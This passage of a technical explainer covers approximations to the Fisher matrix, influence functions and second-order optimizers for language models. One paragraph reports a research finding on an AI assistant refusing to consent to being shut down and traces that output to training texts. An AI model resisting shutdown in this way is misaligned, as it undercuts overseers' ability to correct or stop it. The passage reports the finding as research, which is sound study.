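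Damping adds another distortion. The simplest implementation adds √λ times the identity to each factor, as one of the algorithms in *Gradient Regularized Natural Gradients* (Dash, Abdi and colleagues, 2026) does. In a direction where A has eigenvalue 1 and S has eigenvalue 0.0001, with λ = 0.0001, ordinary damping would divide the gradient by 0.0002, while damping the factors separately divides it by 0.0102, about 51 times as much.

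Dash and colleagues also reuse the same inverses for several training steps, which they report often cuts training time by orders of magnitude compared with inverting at every step. They saw occasional instability when the damping changed while old inverses were still in use, so they added a correction to the inverses that takes little compute.

### Corrected eigenvalues

EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, dates from 2018. It keeps the eigenvectors of K-FAC and replaces the eigenvalues:

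1. Find the eigenvectors of the two factors, A = Q_A Λ_A Q_Aᵀ and S = Q_S Λ_S Q_Sᵀ.
2. Go through the data again, rotate each sampled score matrix into these coordinates (Q_Sᵀ eaᵀ Q_A), and average the squares of its entries. The result is a 4,096 × 4,096 table Λ of corrected eigenvalues.
3. To apply the damped inverse to a gradient V, rotate it in the same way, divide each entry by the matching entry of Λ + λ, and rotate back.

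*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) gives the third step as Q_S[(Q_SᵀVQ_A)/(Λ + λ)]Q_Aᵀ, dividing entry by entry. K-FAC would replace Λ with products of an eigenvalue of A and an eigenvalue of S. EK-FAC recovers the correct value of 0.01 in the one-weight example, and it applies ordinary damping exactly.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) cites a proof that EK-FAC is at least as accurate as K-FAC in the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared errors over all entries. This holds because, once the eigenvectors are fixed, the best diagonal matrix in those coordinates is the one with the true diagonal entries. But the guarantee concerns the error in F, where large eigenvalues dominate the norm, while a natural-gradient step depends on the inverse of F, where small eigenvalues dominate. EK-FAC also can't rotate the eigenvectors, so rescaling won't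 recover directions in the true block that don't factor into an input part and an output part.

### Low rank and random projection

A low-rank approximation keeps only the k eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues. Alternatively, one can keep the scores of N samples as they are. With the scores as the rows of an N × n matrix U, the identity

(UᵀU + λI)⁻¹Uᵀ = Uᵀ(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹

turns an n × n inversion into an N × N one. (This is a form of the Woodbury identity.) No structure is lost beyond the choice of samples, but storing 160 scores for the 7-billion-parameter model takes 4.5 terabytes. In small networks Shrestha used TENGraD, a method that applies the identity one layer at a time and avoids storing the full scores by working with a and e.

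A low-rank approximation is inaccurate in the directions it drops. With damping λ, it treats their eigenvalues as zero and divides the gradient by λ there, which makes the step too large wherever the true eigenvalue is comparable to λ or larger. Some methods instead remove these directions from the gradient, so the step has no component along them.

Random projection multiplies every score by the same random matrix with m rows, where m is much smaller than n, and then inverts the m × m Fisher matrix of the shortened scores. A program can regenerate the random matrix from a seed instead of storing it. The projection approximately preserves inner products between scores, but not the quantity gᵀF⁻¹g, which sets the size of a natural-gradient step. Projecting restricts steps to m directions, so the projected value of gᵀF⁻¹g can never exceed the true one. The shortfall tends to be worse for gradients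 that lie in directions of low curvature, so a single scaling factor usually can't correct it for all gradients.

### Matrix-vector products

The last option is an iterative solver, which, as explained earlier, never forms F. The usual iteration for the damped system starts with some v and repeats

v ← v + α(g − (F + λI)v),

estimating F from a fresh batch each time. This converges on average to the damped natural gradient if α is small enough, and it needs to store only a few vectors of the model's size. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, point out that conjugate gradients, the other common solver, struggles with such noisy batches.

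Here the errors come from stopping too early. Wang and colleagues show that stopping after J iterations has about the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping λ. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, stopping after a thousand iterations adds 0.01, which is ten times the chosen damping. At that point, the solution in a direction with eigenvalue zero is only 9.5% of its correct value, although directions with large eigenvalues converged long before.

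ASTRA multiplies the correction in each iteration by the damped EK-FAC inverse. If it starts from zero with α = 1, the first iteration gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later iterations remove the errors caused by EK-FAC's assumptions. It usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations, while the plain version can need thousands.

The storage for the example layer ranges over seven orders of magnitude:

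| Method | Numbers stored | At four bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Full block | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 PB |
| Top 100 eigenvectors | 1.7 billion | 6.7 GB |
| EK-FAC | 50.3 million | 201 MB |
| K-FAC | 33.6 million | 134 MB |
| Diagonal | 16.8 million | 67 MB |
| Random projection to 4,096 dimensions | 16.8 million | 67 MB |
| Matrix-vector products | 16.8 million per vector | 67 MB per vector |

### Whose labels?

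All of these methods use scores, and computing a score requires an outcome. As noted earlier, the Fisher matrix uses outcomes drawn from the model, while the empirical Fisher uses the training labels, which is convenient because training already computes those gradients. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) argue in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that, despite its name, the empirical Fisher is not a sample estimate of the Fisher matrix, because the labels don't come from the distribution that the definition requires.

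In the earlier yes/no example, the true probability of "yes" is 0.5 and the model, with log-odds as its parameter, gives 0.1, so the Fisher matrix is 0.09. The empirical Fisher is the average of 0.9² and 0.1², or 0.41, so using it gives a step less than a quarter as long as the natural-gradient step.

Kunstner and colleagues examine the defence that the empirical Fisher is itself a Gauss–Newton matrix if the softmax counts as part of the network and only the logarithm counts as the loss. They accept this but reply that it loses the usual guarantee that the Gauss–Newton matrix approaches the Hessian as the fit improves. That guarantee depends on the slope of the loss with respect to the network's outputs going to zero, and the slope of −log p is −1/p, which is never zero for a probability.

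A least-squares problem with one data point and one parameter shows how the empirical Fisher can fail. If the prediction is off by r, the gradient is r and the Fisher matrix is 1, so the natural-gradient step is r, which is exactly the right length. The empirical Fisher is r², so its step is 1/r. When r is 0.01, that step is 100, which is 10,000 times too long.

The other defence, that the two matrices agree once the model fits the data well, holds in the yes/no model, where both equal 0.25 when the model's probability reaches 0.5. But Kunstner and colleagues show that it requires a model that can represent the true distribution exactly, and enough data to find it. A logistic regression with the wrong assumptions can have an arbitrarily wrong empirical Fisher even at its minimum with unlimited data. Their misspecified examples classified at least 85% of cases correctly, against 73% for the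 well-specified one, so high accuracy is not evidence that the matrices agree. Large networks have a different problem because they can fit their training labels almost perfectly, which drives the empirical Fisher toward zero while the Hessian generally stays positive.

In their experiments on linear models, the empirical Fisher worked well on one classification dataset but gave badly scaled steps on another. On a housing-price regression, its steps sometimes pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient. They suggest that methods built on the empirical Fisher succeed because the matrix measures gradient noise and lets the optimizer take smaller steps where the noise is large, rather than because it approximates the natural gradient. The best known of these methods is Adam, which uses the square root of a diagonal version of the matrix.

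They recommend fixing this by drawing one label from the model for each context. This gives an unbiased estimate of F, and building the matrix takes no more work than with the training labels, although the sampled labels need their own backward pass. They also warn that third parties have reimplemented K-FAC and other Fisher-based algorithms with training labels, so you can't tell from a method's name which matrix the code computes.

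In *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) try to keep using the training labels, which is convenient. They show that an empirical-Fisher step lowers the loss by the same amount on every example in the batch, to first order. The step therefore moves 100 times as far along the gradient of an example whose gradient has length 0.01 as along that of an example whose gradient has length 1, although the first example is probably already well fitted.

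The improved version sets a target loss reduction for each example proportional to the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the logits, which shrinks as the example becomes well fitted. In matrix form, it divides each example's gradient outer product by that squared length. For least-squares regression, the resulting step equals the natural gradient. For a softmax, it corresponds to a Gauss–Newton method that leaves out the curvature of the softmax, so a confident prediction that hardly contributes to F counts as much as an uncertain one.

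Wu and colleagues tested the methods on 15 fine-tuning tasks that changed only a small set of added parameters, so that they could compute each step exactly. On seven language tasks with prompt tuning, which trains only a few vectors placed before the input, the improved empirical Fisher had an average test score of 79.3, compared with 69.7 for a Fisher matrix with one sampled label per example, 67.4 for plain gradient descent and 48.1 for the original empirical Fisher. The well-tuned standard optimizer scored 77.1. But these runs used almost no damping, which favours the improved version. With damping tuned separately for each task and stage of training, the one-sample Fisher matrix came close to it in direction, but the best damping value kept changing.

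### Sampling noise

The one-sample estimate is right on average, but it can be very noisy. In the yes/no model with log-odds as its parameter, F is about 0.001 when the probability θ of "yes" is 0.001. The squared score is 0.998 if the sampled answer is "yes" and 0.000001 if it is "no". With 100 samples, there is a 90% chance of drawing no "yes", which makes the estimate a thousand times too small. The relative variance of one squared score is (1 − 2θ)²/(θ(1 − θ)), so a relative standard error of 10% takes about 700 samples at θ = 0.1 and about 100,000 at θ = 0.001.

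This explains why Wu and colleagues found a milder form of the same weakness in the one-sample Fisher matrix and the empirical Fisher. When a model is confident and right, a label drawn from it is nearly always the training label.

Estimating F from a different formula can reduce the noise. F is also the average of −H(x), the negative second derivative of the log-probability, as shown in the derivation of the quadratic approximation. Soen and Sun (2024), in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, compare two common random estimators of the diagonal, one based on each formula. They conclude that the variances are too large to neglect and depend on how nonlinear the model is in each group of parameters. With log-odds as the parameter, −H is θ(1 − θ) whatever the answer, so a single sample gives F exactly. With the probability as the parameter, the two formulas give identical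 numbers for each answer, so neither is less noisy. For a deep network, second derivatives take more computation than first derivatives.

Estimating a full matrix takes more samples than estimating its diagonal, because every eigenvalue has to be accurate. For independent, normally distributed vectors whose true second-moment matrix is the identity, every true eigenvalue is 1. Random matrix theory gives estimated eigenvalues from 0.25 to 2.25 with four samples per dimension, and from 0.81 to 1.21 with 100. At 100 samples per dimension, a K-FAC factor of the example layer requires about 410,000 samples, and the layer's full block requires 1.7 billion. Real text needs more, since neighbouring tokens are far from independent. With fewer samples than dimensions, some estimated eigenvalues are exactly zero, a problem Dash and colleagues report for the factor S when they compute it from a single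 batch.

The factor A depends only on the layer's inputs, which the context determines, so sampling labels adds no noise to it. Only S and EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues depend on the labels.

### Tracing outputs to training data

The largest published uses of these approximations are in influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if its training data were slightly different. If the trained weights minimize the average loss over N examples, removing one example with gradient g_m shifts them by about H⁻¹g_m/N, where H is the Hessian. This changes an output with gradient q by about qᵀH⁻¹g_m/N. Since H may not be invertible, researchers replace it with the damped Gauss–Newton matrix, which for a language model is F + λI. The calculation therefore requires one damped natural-gradient solve for the output, followed by an inner product with each training example's gradient.

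*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier case it cites had 300 million. Anthropic, where much of the team worked, lists four model sizes, the smallest with 810 million parameters.

One test examined an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential training texts only shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the refusal. For the largest model, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer asks its crew to stay. Across many outputs, influence was spread over many texts, which suggests that typical answers aren't copied from a few documents. Influence fell to almost nothing when the order of key phrases in the training text was reversed.

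The team acknowledged several limits. They covered only the weights of the multilayer perceptrons (the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time), ignored fine-tuning, and searched only a fraction of the training text. They also checked EK-FAC against a local counterfactual, in which a penalty keeps the model's weights and predictions near their current values, rather than against actual retraining.

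Researchers disagree about how well the scores predict the results of retraining. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in the approximate inverse, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and the definition of influence itself, because a change in the weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour. A better Fisher approximation can help only with the errors in the inverse.

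Two studies in 2025 measured the benefit by retraining models on many random halves of the data and computing the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. Using ASTRA in place of EK-FAC, with predictions averaged over several training runs, Wang and colleagues raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.6 on a convolutional image classifier. EK-FAC needs extra assumptions for convolutional networks, and gains elsewhere were smaller. Restricting the calculation to directions of high curvature made the predictions worse, which is evidence against using low-rank methods for this purpose.

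Hong and colleagues split the loss of accuracy into stages, starting from the exact Hessian and ending at K-FAC. The percentages below are for networks of eight layers with 16 units each, trained to recognize small images of digits:

| Approximation added | Share of matrix error, 100 epochs | Share of correlation lost, 100 epochs | Share of matrix error, 1,000 epochs | Share of correlation lost, 1,000 epochs |
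|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton for Hessian | 3% | 19% | under 1% | 5% |
| One block per layer | 13% | 26% | 8% | 47% |
| EK-FAC within blocks | 27% | 30% | 51% | 9% |
| K-FAC eigenvalues | 58% | 24% | 41% | 39% |

Going from EK-FAC to K-FAC caused the largest share of the error at 100 epochs, which is a good reason to make the extra pass over the data that EK-FAC needs. But the size of an error doesn't reliably predict how much it harms the results. After 1,000 epochs, dropping the cross-layer entries caused 8% of the error and 47% of the lost correlation, though by then the methods gave similar results and little correlation was lost overall. These findings don't establish what happens in a large transformer. The largest language model in either study was GPT-2, which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 times to get their ground truth, and nobody can do that with a model of 52 billion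 parameters.

EK-FAC and K-FAC remained the usual choices in 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents ASTRA as the next step after them. The method in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reduces the space needed to store training gradients. It rotates each gradient into EK-FAC coordinates, keeps a subset of them, divides by the square roots of the eigenvalues, and stores each remaining coordinate in one bit instead of the usual 32. It keeps the gradient of the output under study at full precision.

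Other papers apply the same methods to new problems. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) uses K-FAC to look for corrupted data, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses curvature to weight the examples for building steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Papers still differ in which layers they cover. *Steering by Influence* includes only the multilayer perceptrons, as Grosse and colleagues did, while *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation of influence functions, includes every linear layer except the one that produces the logits.

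### Checking an approximation

One can test an approximate inverse without knowing the true one by multiplying its solution v for a gradient g by the true damped matrix, using matrix-vector products, and comparing the result with g. Hong and colleagues measured error this way, using the Hessian without damping. The test should use contexts and sampled labels that were not used to build the approximation, or the approximation will look better than it is.

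An approximate natural gradient can have a small residual and still be far from the exact one. Suppose F has eigenvalues 1 and 0.0001, and the gradient g is (1, 0.01) in the eigenvector basis. The natural gradient is then (1, 100). An approximation that drops the second direction returns (1, 0). Multiplying this by F gives (1, 0), which differs from g by only 1%.

Wu and colleagues use a measure that catches this. For a proposed step d it is

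γ(d) = √(dᵀFd) / |dᵀg|,

which is smallest for the natural gradient and needs only one product with F. The largest fall in the loss that the quadratic model allows along d is 1/(2γ²). In the example this is 0.5 for the approximation and 1 for the natural gradient, so the step with a 1% residual gives up half of the available progress. Since γ ignores the length of d, the step size needs its own check against the measured KL divergence.

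How accurate the inverse must be depends on its use. For a training step, γ only needs to be enough lower than for the plain gradient to justify the extra computation, because the next step can correct this one's errors. Wang and colleagues likewise argue that attribution warrants a more accurate inverse than training does. For influence scores, one can run a few hundred ASTRA iterations on a sample of outputs and check whether the EK-FAC ranking of training examples changes. If it does, that ranking isn't reliable. Otherwise the inverse is probably good enough, but only retraining, on a smaller model if necessary, can test whether the scores predict behaviour.

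When the matrix is used to measure distance, the test is more direct because the inverse doesn't matter. The test compares ½ dᵀF̂d, where F̂ is the approximate matrix and d is a small weight change, with the KL divergence that the change causes on fresh contexts. The changes tested should be of the kind that will occur in practice, such as the difference between two checkpoints of a fine-tuning run, scaled down until the quadratic approximation should hold. Random directions are a poor substitute because the interactions between weights average out in them, so a diagonal matrix can give nearly the right length for a random change and still be wrong by a large factor for a trained one.

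## How much Fisher geometry speeds up the training of language models

Few developers compute a natural-gradient step when they train a language model. They use optimizers that turn gradients into weight changes with less computation. Adam has long been the default, while the newer Shampoo, SOAP and Muon treat each layer's weights as a matrix. Researchers have derived these leading optimizers as approximations to a natural-gradient or Gauss–Newton step, but all four depart far enough from the exact step that their success alone isn't evidence that Fisher geometry speeds up training.

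### Adam

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014. For each weight θ it keeps a running average m of the gradient, called the momentum, and a running average v of the squared gradient. The update is

θ ← θ − α m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW, the usual version for language models, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

Kingma and Ba noted that v approximates the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, so dividing by v would give a diagonal natural-gradient step. Adam divides by the square root of v instead. In the earlier least-squares example, a prediction off by r led to a step of 1/r. Dividing by the square root gives r/|r|, which is always 1 or −1. This keeps the step from growing without bound as the fit improves, but the step no longer depends on the size of the error.

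Dividing by √v instead of v also loses the natural gradient's invariance to units. Suppose we record a weight in units 10 times smaller, so its value becomes 10 times larger. Its gradient becomes 10 times smaller, and v becomes 100 times smaller. Dividing by v would make the numerical step 10 times larger, which is the same change in the original units. Dividing by √v leaves the numerical step unchanged, so the change in the original units is 10 times smaller.

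Adam squares the average gradient of each batch, whereas the empirical Fisher averages the squared gradients of single examples. Suppose a weight's gradient has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1 across examples. Its empirical Fisher entry is 1.01, but with batches of 1,000 independent examples, Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, is about 0.011. The typical step is then 0.1/√0.011, or 0.95 times the learning rate α. With batches of ten it is 0.30 times α. Adam therefore moves a weight less when its gradient is noisy, and with very large batches it moves every weight by close to α, whatever the gradient's size.

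Finally, v is out of date because it averages over roughly the last hundred steps, at a typical decay rate of 0.99, and the weights move during that time.

### Shampoo and SOAP

Adam rescales each weight separately, so it cannot represent interactions between weights. Shampoo, which dates from 2018, uses the fact that the gradient of a layer is a matrix G. It accumulates two smaller matrices, L from GGᵀ and R from GᵀG, and updates the weights by

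W ← W − α L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4).

In Shampoo, the matrix L describes how the gradients for different outputs of a layer vary together, and R does the same for the inputs. Like K-FAC, Shampoo replaces a very large matrix with a Kronecker product of two small ones, but it computes them from the training gradients alone.

Shampoo applies much less than a full inverse of the curvature. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, cites a result that the best Kronecker approximation to a layer's Gauss–Newton matrix is proportional to the product of L and R. Inverting that product would give the update L⁻¹GR⁻¹, so Shampoo applies only the fourth root of the inverse. *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?* (Frans, Abbeel and Levine, 2025) starts from the product of √L and √R instead, which makes Shampoo's exponent a square root, as in Adam. If curvature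 differs by a factor of 10,000 between two directions, a Gauss–Newton step corrects for the whole difference, while a square root corrects for a factor of 100 and a fourth root for a factor of 10.

SOAP, from 2024, finds the eigenvectors of L and R, rotates the gradient into those coordinates, runs Adam there and rotates the result back. EK-FAC has the same structure, but SOAP uses training labels, keeps Adam's square root and averages over past steps.

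### Muon

Muon, also from 2024, stores no curvature estimate. It treats the momentum M as a product UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are orthonormal and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, and it replaces every singular value with 1. The step is therefore UVᵀ. To avoid computing U and V, the usual version scales M to unit size and applies

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.775 XXᵀX + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

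five times. This takes a singular value of 0.1 to 0.34, then 0.99, and afterwards keeps it between about 0.7 and 1.1.

Without running averages, Shampoo gives the same step. If G = UΣVᵀ, then L^(−1/4) = UΣ^(−1/2)Uᵀ and R^(−1/4) = VΣ^(−1/2)Vᵀ, so Σ cancels in the product L^(−1/4)GR^(−1/4), leaving UVᵀ. With running averages, the two steps can differ. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out that this is because the eigenvectors of the accumulated matrices need not match those of the current gradient.

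A small example shows how Adam and Muon differ. A 2 × 2 gradient with 1.01 on the diagonal and 0.99 off it has singular values 2 and 0.02. Adam's first step is a matrix of four ones, which has singular values 2 and 0, so it doesn't move the weights at all in the direction with the smaller singular value. Muon's step is the identity matrix, which moves the weights equally in both directions.

Suppose the gradient is 100 times smaller in one direction than in another. Near a minimum, the gradient along a direction is roughly the curvature times the distance to the minimum, so whether Muon or plain gradient descent takes the better step depends on which factor makes the gradient small. If the minimum is equally far away in both directions, the first direction must have 100 times less curvature, and a Newton step moves equally in both, as Muon does. If the curvature is the same and the minimum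 is 100 times closer in the first direction, gradient descent moves in the right proportions.

In *The Newton-Muon Optimizer*, Du and Su (2026) base a derivation on the equal-distance case. They use K-FAC's model of a layer's curvature, under which G is proportional to H(W − W*)ZZᵀ, where W* is a nearby minimum, Z holds the layer's inputs and H is the curvature with respect to the layer's outputs. They also assume that W − W* has no preferred direction, which makes it proportional to an orthogonal matrix. Multiplying an orthogonal matrix by a positive-definite one doesn't change its UVᵀ. Replacing the singular values of G(ZZᵀ)⁻¹ with 1 therefore removes H, with no need to estimate it, and leaves the Newton step.

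Muon is the special case in which ZZᵀ is a multiple of the identity. Du and Su found that ZZᵀ is very far from that in practice. When they restored ZZᵀ to the update, they reached a target loss on a GPT-2 training benchmark in 6% fewer steps and 4% less time. However, Sengupta, Wang and Brunswic tested a related correction for the inputs in *Equal Steps, Unequal Curvature* (2026) and found that it raised the loss by up to 0.06 nats.

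### Gains on a small model

Frans and colleagues compared these optimizers on a GPT-2-style model with 162 million parameters, tuning the learning rate, weight decay and averaging constants separately for each. The table gives the number of steps each optimizer needed to match Adam's loss. The last column multiplies steps by time per step. The storage figures are for the 4,096 × 4,096 layer used earlier and exclude any cached roots.

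| Optimizer | Numbers stored | Steps, relative to Adam | Time per step | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 33.6 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shampoo, refreshed every 10 steps | 50.3 million | 0.80–0.83 | 3.2 | 2.6–2.7 |
| SOAP, refreshed every 10 steps | 100.7 million | 0.66–0.68 | 3.1 | 2.0–2.1 |
| SOAP, refreshed every 100 steps | 100.7 million | 0.71–0.74 | 1.2 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Muon | 16.8 million | 0.80–0.83 | 1.07 | 0.86–0.89 |
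| AdaMuon (Muon with Adam's v) | 33.6 million | 0.74–0.77 | 1.07 | 0.79–0.82 |

The most accurate version of SOAP took a third fewer steps than Adam but twice as much time. The versions that were faster than Adam saved between 11% and 21% of the time. Earlier results for K-FAC are similar. *Towards Guided Descent* (Nagwekar, 2025) cites an 18% time saving over Adam in training BERT, an older language model.

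### What a full Gauss–Newton step achieves

In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) studied how much performance these approximations lose. They trained LLaMA-style models with 45 and 150 million parameters on C4, a corpus of web text, using full Gauss–Newton steps. These are natural-gradient steps because the Gauss–Newton matrix equals the Fisher matrix for this loss.

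They avoided forming the matrix by minimizing a quadratic function whose minimum is the Gauss–Newton step. To get this function, they replaced the network with its linear approximation at the current weights, and the loss with its quadratic approximation in the logits. They looked for the minimum with Muon, using a new slice of the batch for each inner step. An inner step requires only one more forward pass than an ordinary training step. They then tried the resulting update at full length and at four shorter lengths, down to a quarter, and kept whichever gave the lowest true loss. Training was unstable without this line search.

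The main experiment measured how many steps each method needed to reach a validation loss of 3.25. Every method used batches so large that even larger ones would hardly have reduced its step count. Muon's figures below are derived from the reported 16-fold gap.

| Method | Steps | Tokens per step | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss–Newton | 54 | 240 million | 13 billion |
| Layerwise Gauss–Newton | 78 | 120 million | 9 billion |
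| SOAP | 292 | 240 million | 70 billion |
| Muon | about 860 | 40 million | about 35 billion |

Each of the 54 steps uses a batch of 240 million tokens and contains about 1,800 inner Muon steps, which run one after another, so the whole run had nearly 100,000 inner steps. An ordinary Muon run with the same small batches, on the 3 billion tokens usual for a model of this size, has about 23,000 steps. Abreu and colleagues estimate a slowdown of roughly 1.5 times, but the running times they list suggest a larger one. On the 45-million-parameter model, with one GPU each, the Gauss–Newton runs took one to two days and the standard optimizers took two to three hours. The method is useful for measuring how much curvature information could help, and Abreu and colleagues present it as a target for methods that need less compute. The inner search stops short of the exact minimum, so a true Gauss–Newton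 step might do better.

Gauss–Newton's advantage appeared only with large batches. When every run used 3 billion tokens, SOAP and Gauss–Newton performed about equally with batches of up to 4 million tokens. With batches of 120 million tokens, which allowed only 20 steps, Gauss–Newton reached a loss of 3.45, while AdamW ended above 4.4.

The layerwise version builds a separate quadratic model for each layer, holding the other layers fixed, and then applies all the changes together. Such steps can overshoot, as in the earlier example of a chain of layers, and Abreu and colleagues had to let the line search shrink them to as little as 4% of their full length. The layerwise version still needed only 1.4 times as many steps as the full one, while SOAP needed 3.7 times as many as the layerwise one. Shampoo, SOAP and Muon also work one layer at a time, so most of their disadvantage probably comes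 from how they treat each layer, through the Kronecker structure, the roots, the training labels or the outdated averages. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. Its larger model had only 12 layers, and ignoring the interactions between layers may slow training more in deeper models.

### Models with billions of parameters

Khona and colleagues trained models of 8 to 72 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens. The larger ones are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (the 72-billion-parameter model uses 8 billion). The team set the learning rates so that AdamW, Muon and SOAP made updates of the same root-mean-square size.

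The public SOAP code refreshes the eigenvectors every ten steps and leaves out the current gradient. With large batches, this made the gradients oscillate and the loss spike early in training. A model with 621 million parameters recovered, but one with 8 billion diverged. Refreshing at every step helped only when Khona and colleagues also included the current gradient.

They then accumulated L and R with KL-Shampoo, which divides each matrix's update by the other matrix. If a gradient has singular values of 1 and 0.001, the ordinary L and R have eigenvalues of 1 and 0.000001, while the KL-Shampoo versions have eigenvalues of 1 and 0.001. This narrower range reduces rounding errors. The change suppressed the remaining spikes and lowered the loss.

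Doubling the batch from 25 million to 50 million tokens made AdamW worse but not Muon. On a 30-billion-parameter model, Muon with the doubled batch had higher average scores than AdamW with the original one in coding (63.7 vs. 62.2) and mathematics (81.6 vs. 79.7). Doubling the batch halves the number of steps, from about 120,000 to 60,000 for 3 trillion tokens, which is useful to a developer with enough GPUs to process the larger batches in parallel. On the 72-billion-parameter model, however, Muon with a doubled batch raised the coding average from 59.0 to 63.5 but lowered the mathematics average from 84.0 to 80.8. SOAP had a slightly lower loss than Muon but needs far more memory.

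Khona and colleagues give no overall speed-up factor. They did not retune AdamW's averaging constants for large batches, so retuning may avoid some of its decline. They suspect that v becomes poorly calibrated when the gradient noise is low, which fits the earlier example of Adam's steps approaching a fixed size.

Several developers of large open models have adopted Muon. Du and Su cite the reports on Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, and *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) cites GLM-4.5, Kimi and DeepSeek-V4 as successes for Shampoo and Muon at scale. Companies that keep their training methods secret may use something else.

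### Curvature or normalization?

Adam and Muon both make the size of a step nearly independent of the size of the gradient. According to a rival explanation, this is why they train models quickly, and any resemblance to a natural gradient is incidental.

Shumaylov and colleagues tested this by building a deliberately absurd optimizer, Kaon, which keeps the gradient's singular vectors but replaces its singular values with random noise. Kaon matched Muon on GPT-2-sized models. In a simplified regression problem, plain gradient descent beat Muon when each used the best possible step size at every step. But the best step size for gradient descent varied widely, while Muon's stayed constant. The researchers conclude that Muon works because it does well with a fixed step size.

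*RMNP* (2026) reports matching or beating Muon by simply dividing each row of the momentum by its length, and *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026) finds no significant advantage for Muon over AdamW in a controlled setting.

Kaon is good evidence that the singular values needn't be equal, but weaker evidence against curvature, because random values also stop the largest singular directions from dominating. In the 2 × 2 example, Kaon would move equally in both directions on average over many steps, as Muon does.

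In *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?*, Paka-Hegde (2026) directly measured Adam's deviation from the natural gradient on problems no larger than a 692-parameter network, using γ, the measure described earlier that is smallest for the natural gradient. On that network, Adam's γ reached about 1,000, yet Adam ended with the lowest training loss, while the exact natural gradient oscillated. Paka-Hegde takes a γ of zero to mean perfect agreement, but the natural gradient's own γ is 1/√(gᵀF⁻¹g), which grows without limit as the gradient g shrinks. A large γ can therefore just mean that training is nearly finished. Dividing Adam's γ by the natural gradient's γ at the same point would remove this effect.

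*Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two optimizers at equal validation loss on a 124-million-parameter model. Their steps were about the same size and had similar predicted first-order progress, so overall step size does not explain Muon's lead. However, the curvature along Adam's steps was 1.76 times as high on average as along Muon's. Muon doesn't measure curvature, so this difference is probably a side effect of how it equalizes the singular values of its update. Gradients tend to be largest in directions of high curvature, and equalizing the singular values shifts movement away from those directions.

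Sengupta and colleagues found that correcting Muon with measured curvature helps slightly, which it should not do if Muon's speed came only from normalization. In a 124-million-parameter model, Muon moved too far along the directions with the largest singular values. Shortening those steps late in training, with the total step size fixed, lowered the final loss by 0.012 nats. Adding a correction for individual neurons brought the gain to 0.016 nats, which Muon would have needed about 4.3% more tokens to match. The best settings in Shumaylov and colleagues' own experiments also gave the largest singular values less weight than Muon does. Both results suggest that the square root corrects too little, as expected if curvature matters.

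Such small gains may not last in larger training runs. Sengupta and colleagues got their largest gain, 0.025 nats, by applying Muon separately to attention's query, key and value matrices. Khona and colleagues saw an early benefit from the same change, but it had disappeared by the end of a run of 1 trillion tokens.

Gradient noise also matters. In Frans and colleagues' tests, Muon equalized the singular values much more accurately than SOAP, but SOAP reached a lower loss. They attribute the difference to Adam's v, which shortens steps where the gradient is noisy. Adding v to Muon lowered the loss from 2.964 to 2.950, and removing it from Adam raised the loss from 2.982 to 3.006. Kunstner and colleagues had suggested that empirical-Fisher methods succeed for the same reason.

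Differences in batch size may explain much of the disagreement in this evidence. With small batches, gradient noise limits progress, so handling noise well matters more than an accurate curvature matrix, and SOAP ties with full Gauss–Newton. With very large batches, the noise shrinks and curvature becomes the main obstacle, as Martens's analysis of second-order methods would predict. Gauss–Newton then needs less than a fifth as many steps as SOAP. In Abreu and colleagues' experiments on a model with 150 million parameters, the change came at around 4 million tokens per batch. Khona and colleagues expect larger models to make good use of larger batches, so the threshold is probably higher for a model with tens of billions of parameters. A run with batches of 25 million tokens could fall on either side of it.

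## Limiting each policy update in reinforcement learning

Unlike Adam, Muon and the other pretraining optimizers, many reinforcement learning methods check how far a step has moved the model's distributions. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for its own actions instead of from examples of correct answers. Its policy is the distribution over actions it produces in each situation, or state. For a language model, the state is the context and the action is the next token.

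A small parameter change can reverse a policy's behaviour. Suppose a policy computes the log-odds of an action by multiplying a weight by an input. If the weight is 0.025 and the input is 100, the log-odds are 2.5 and the action's probability is 0.92. Lowering the weight by 0.05 brings the log-odds to −2.5 and the probability to 0.08.

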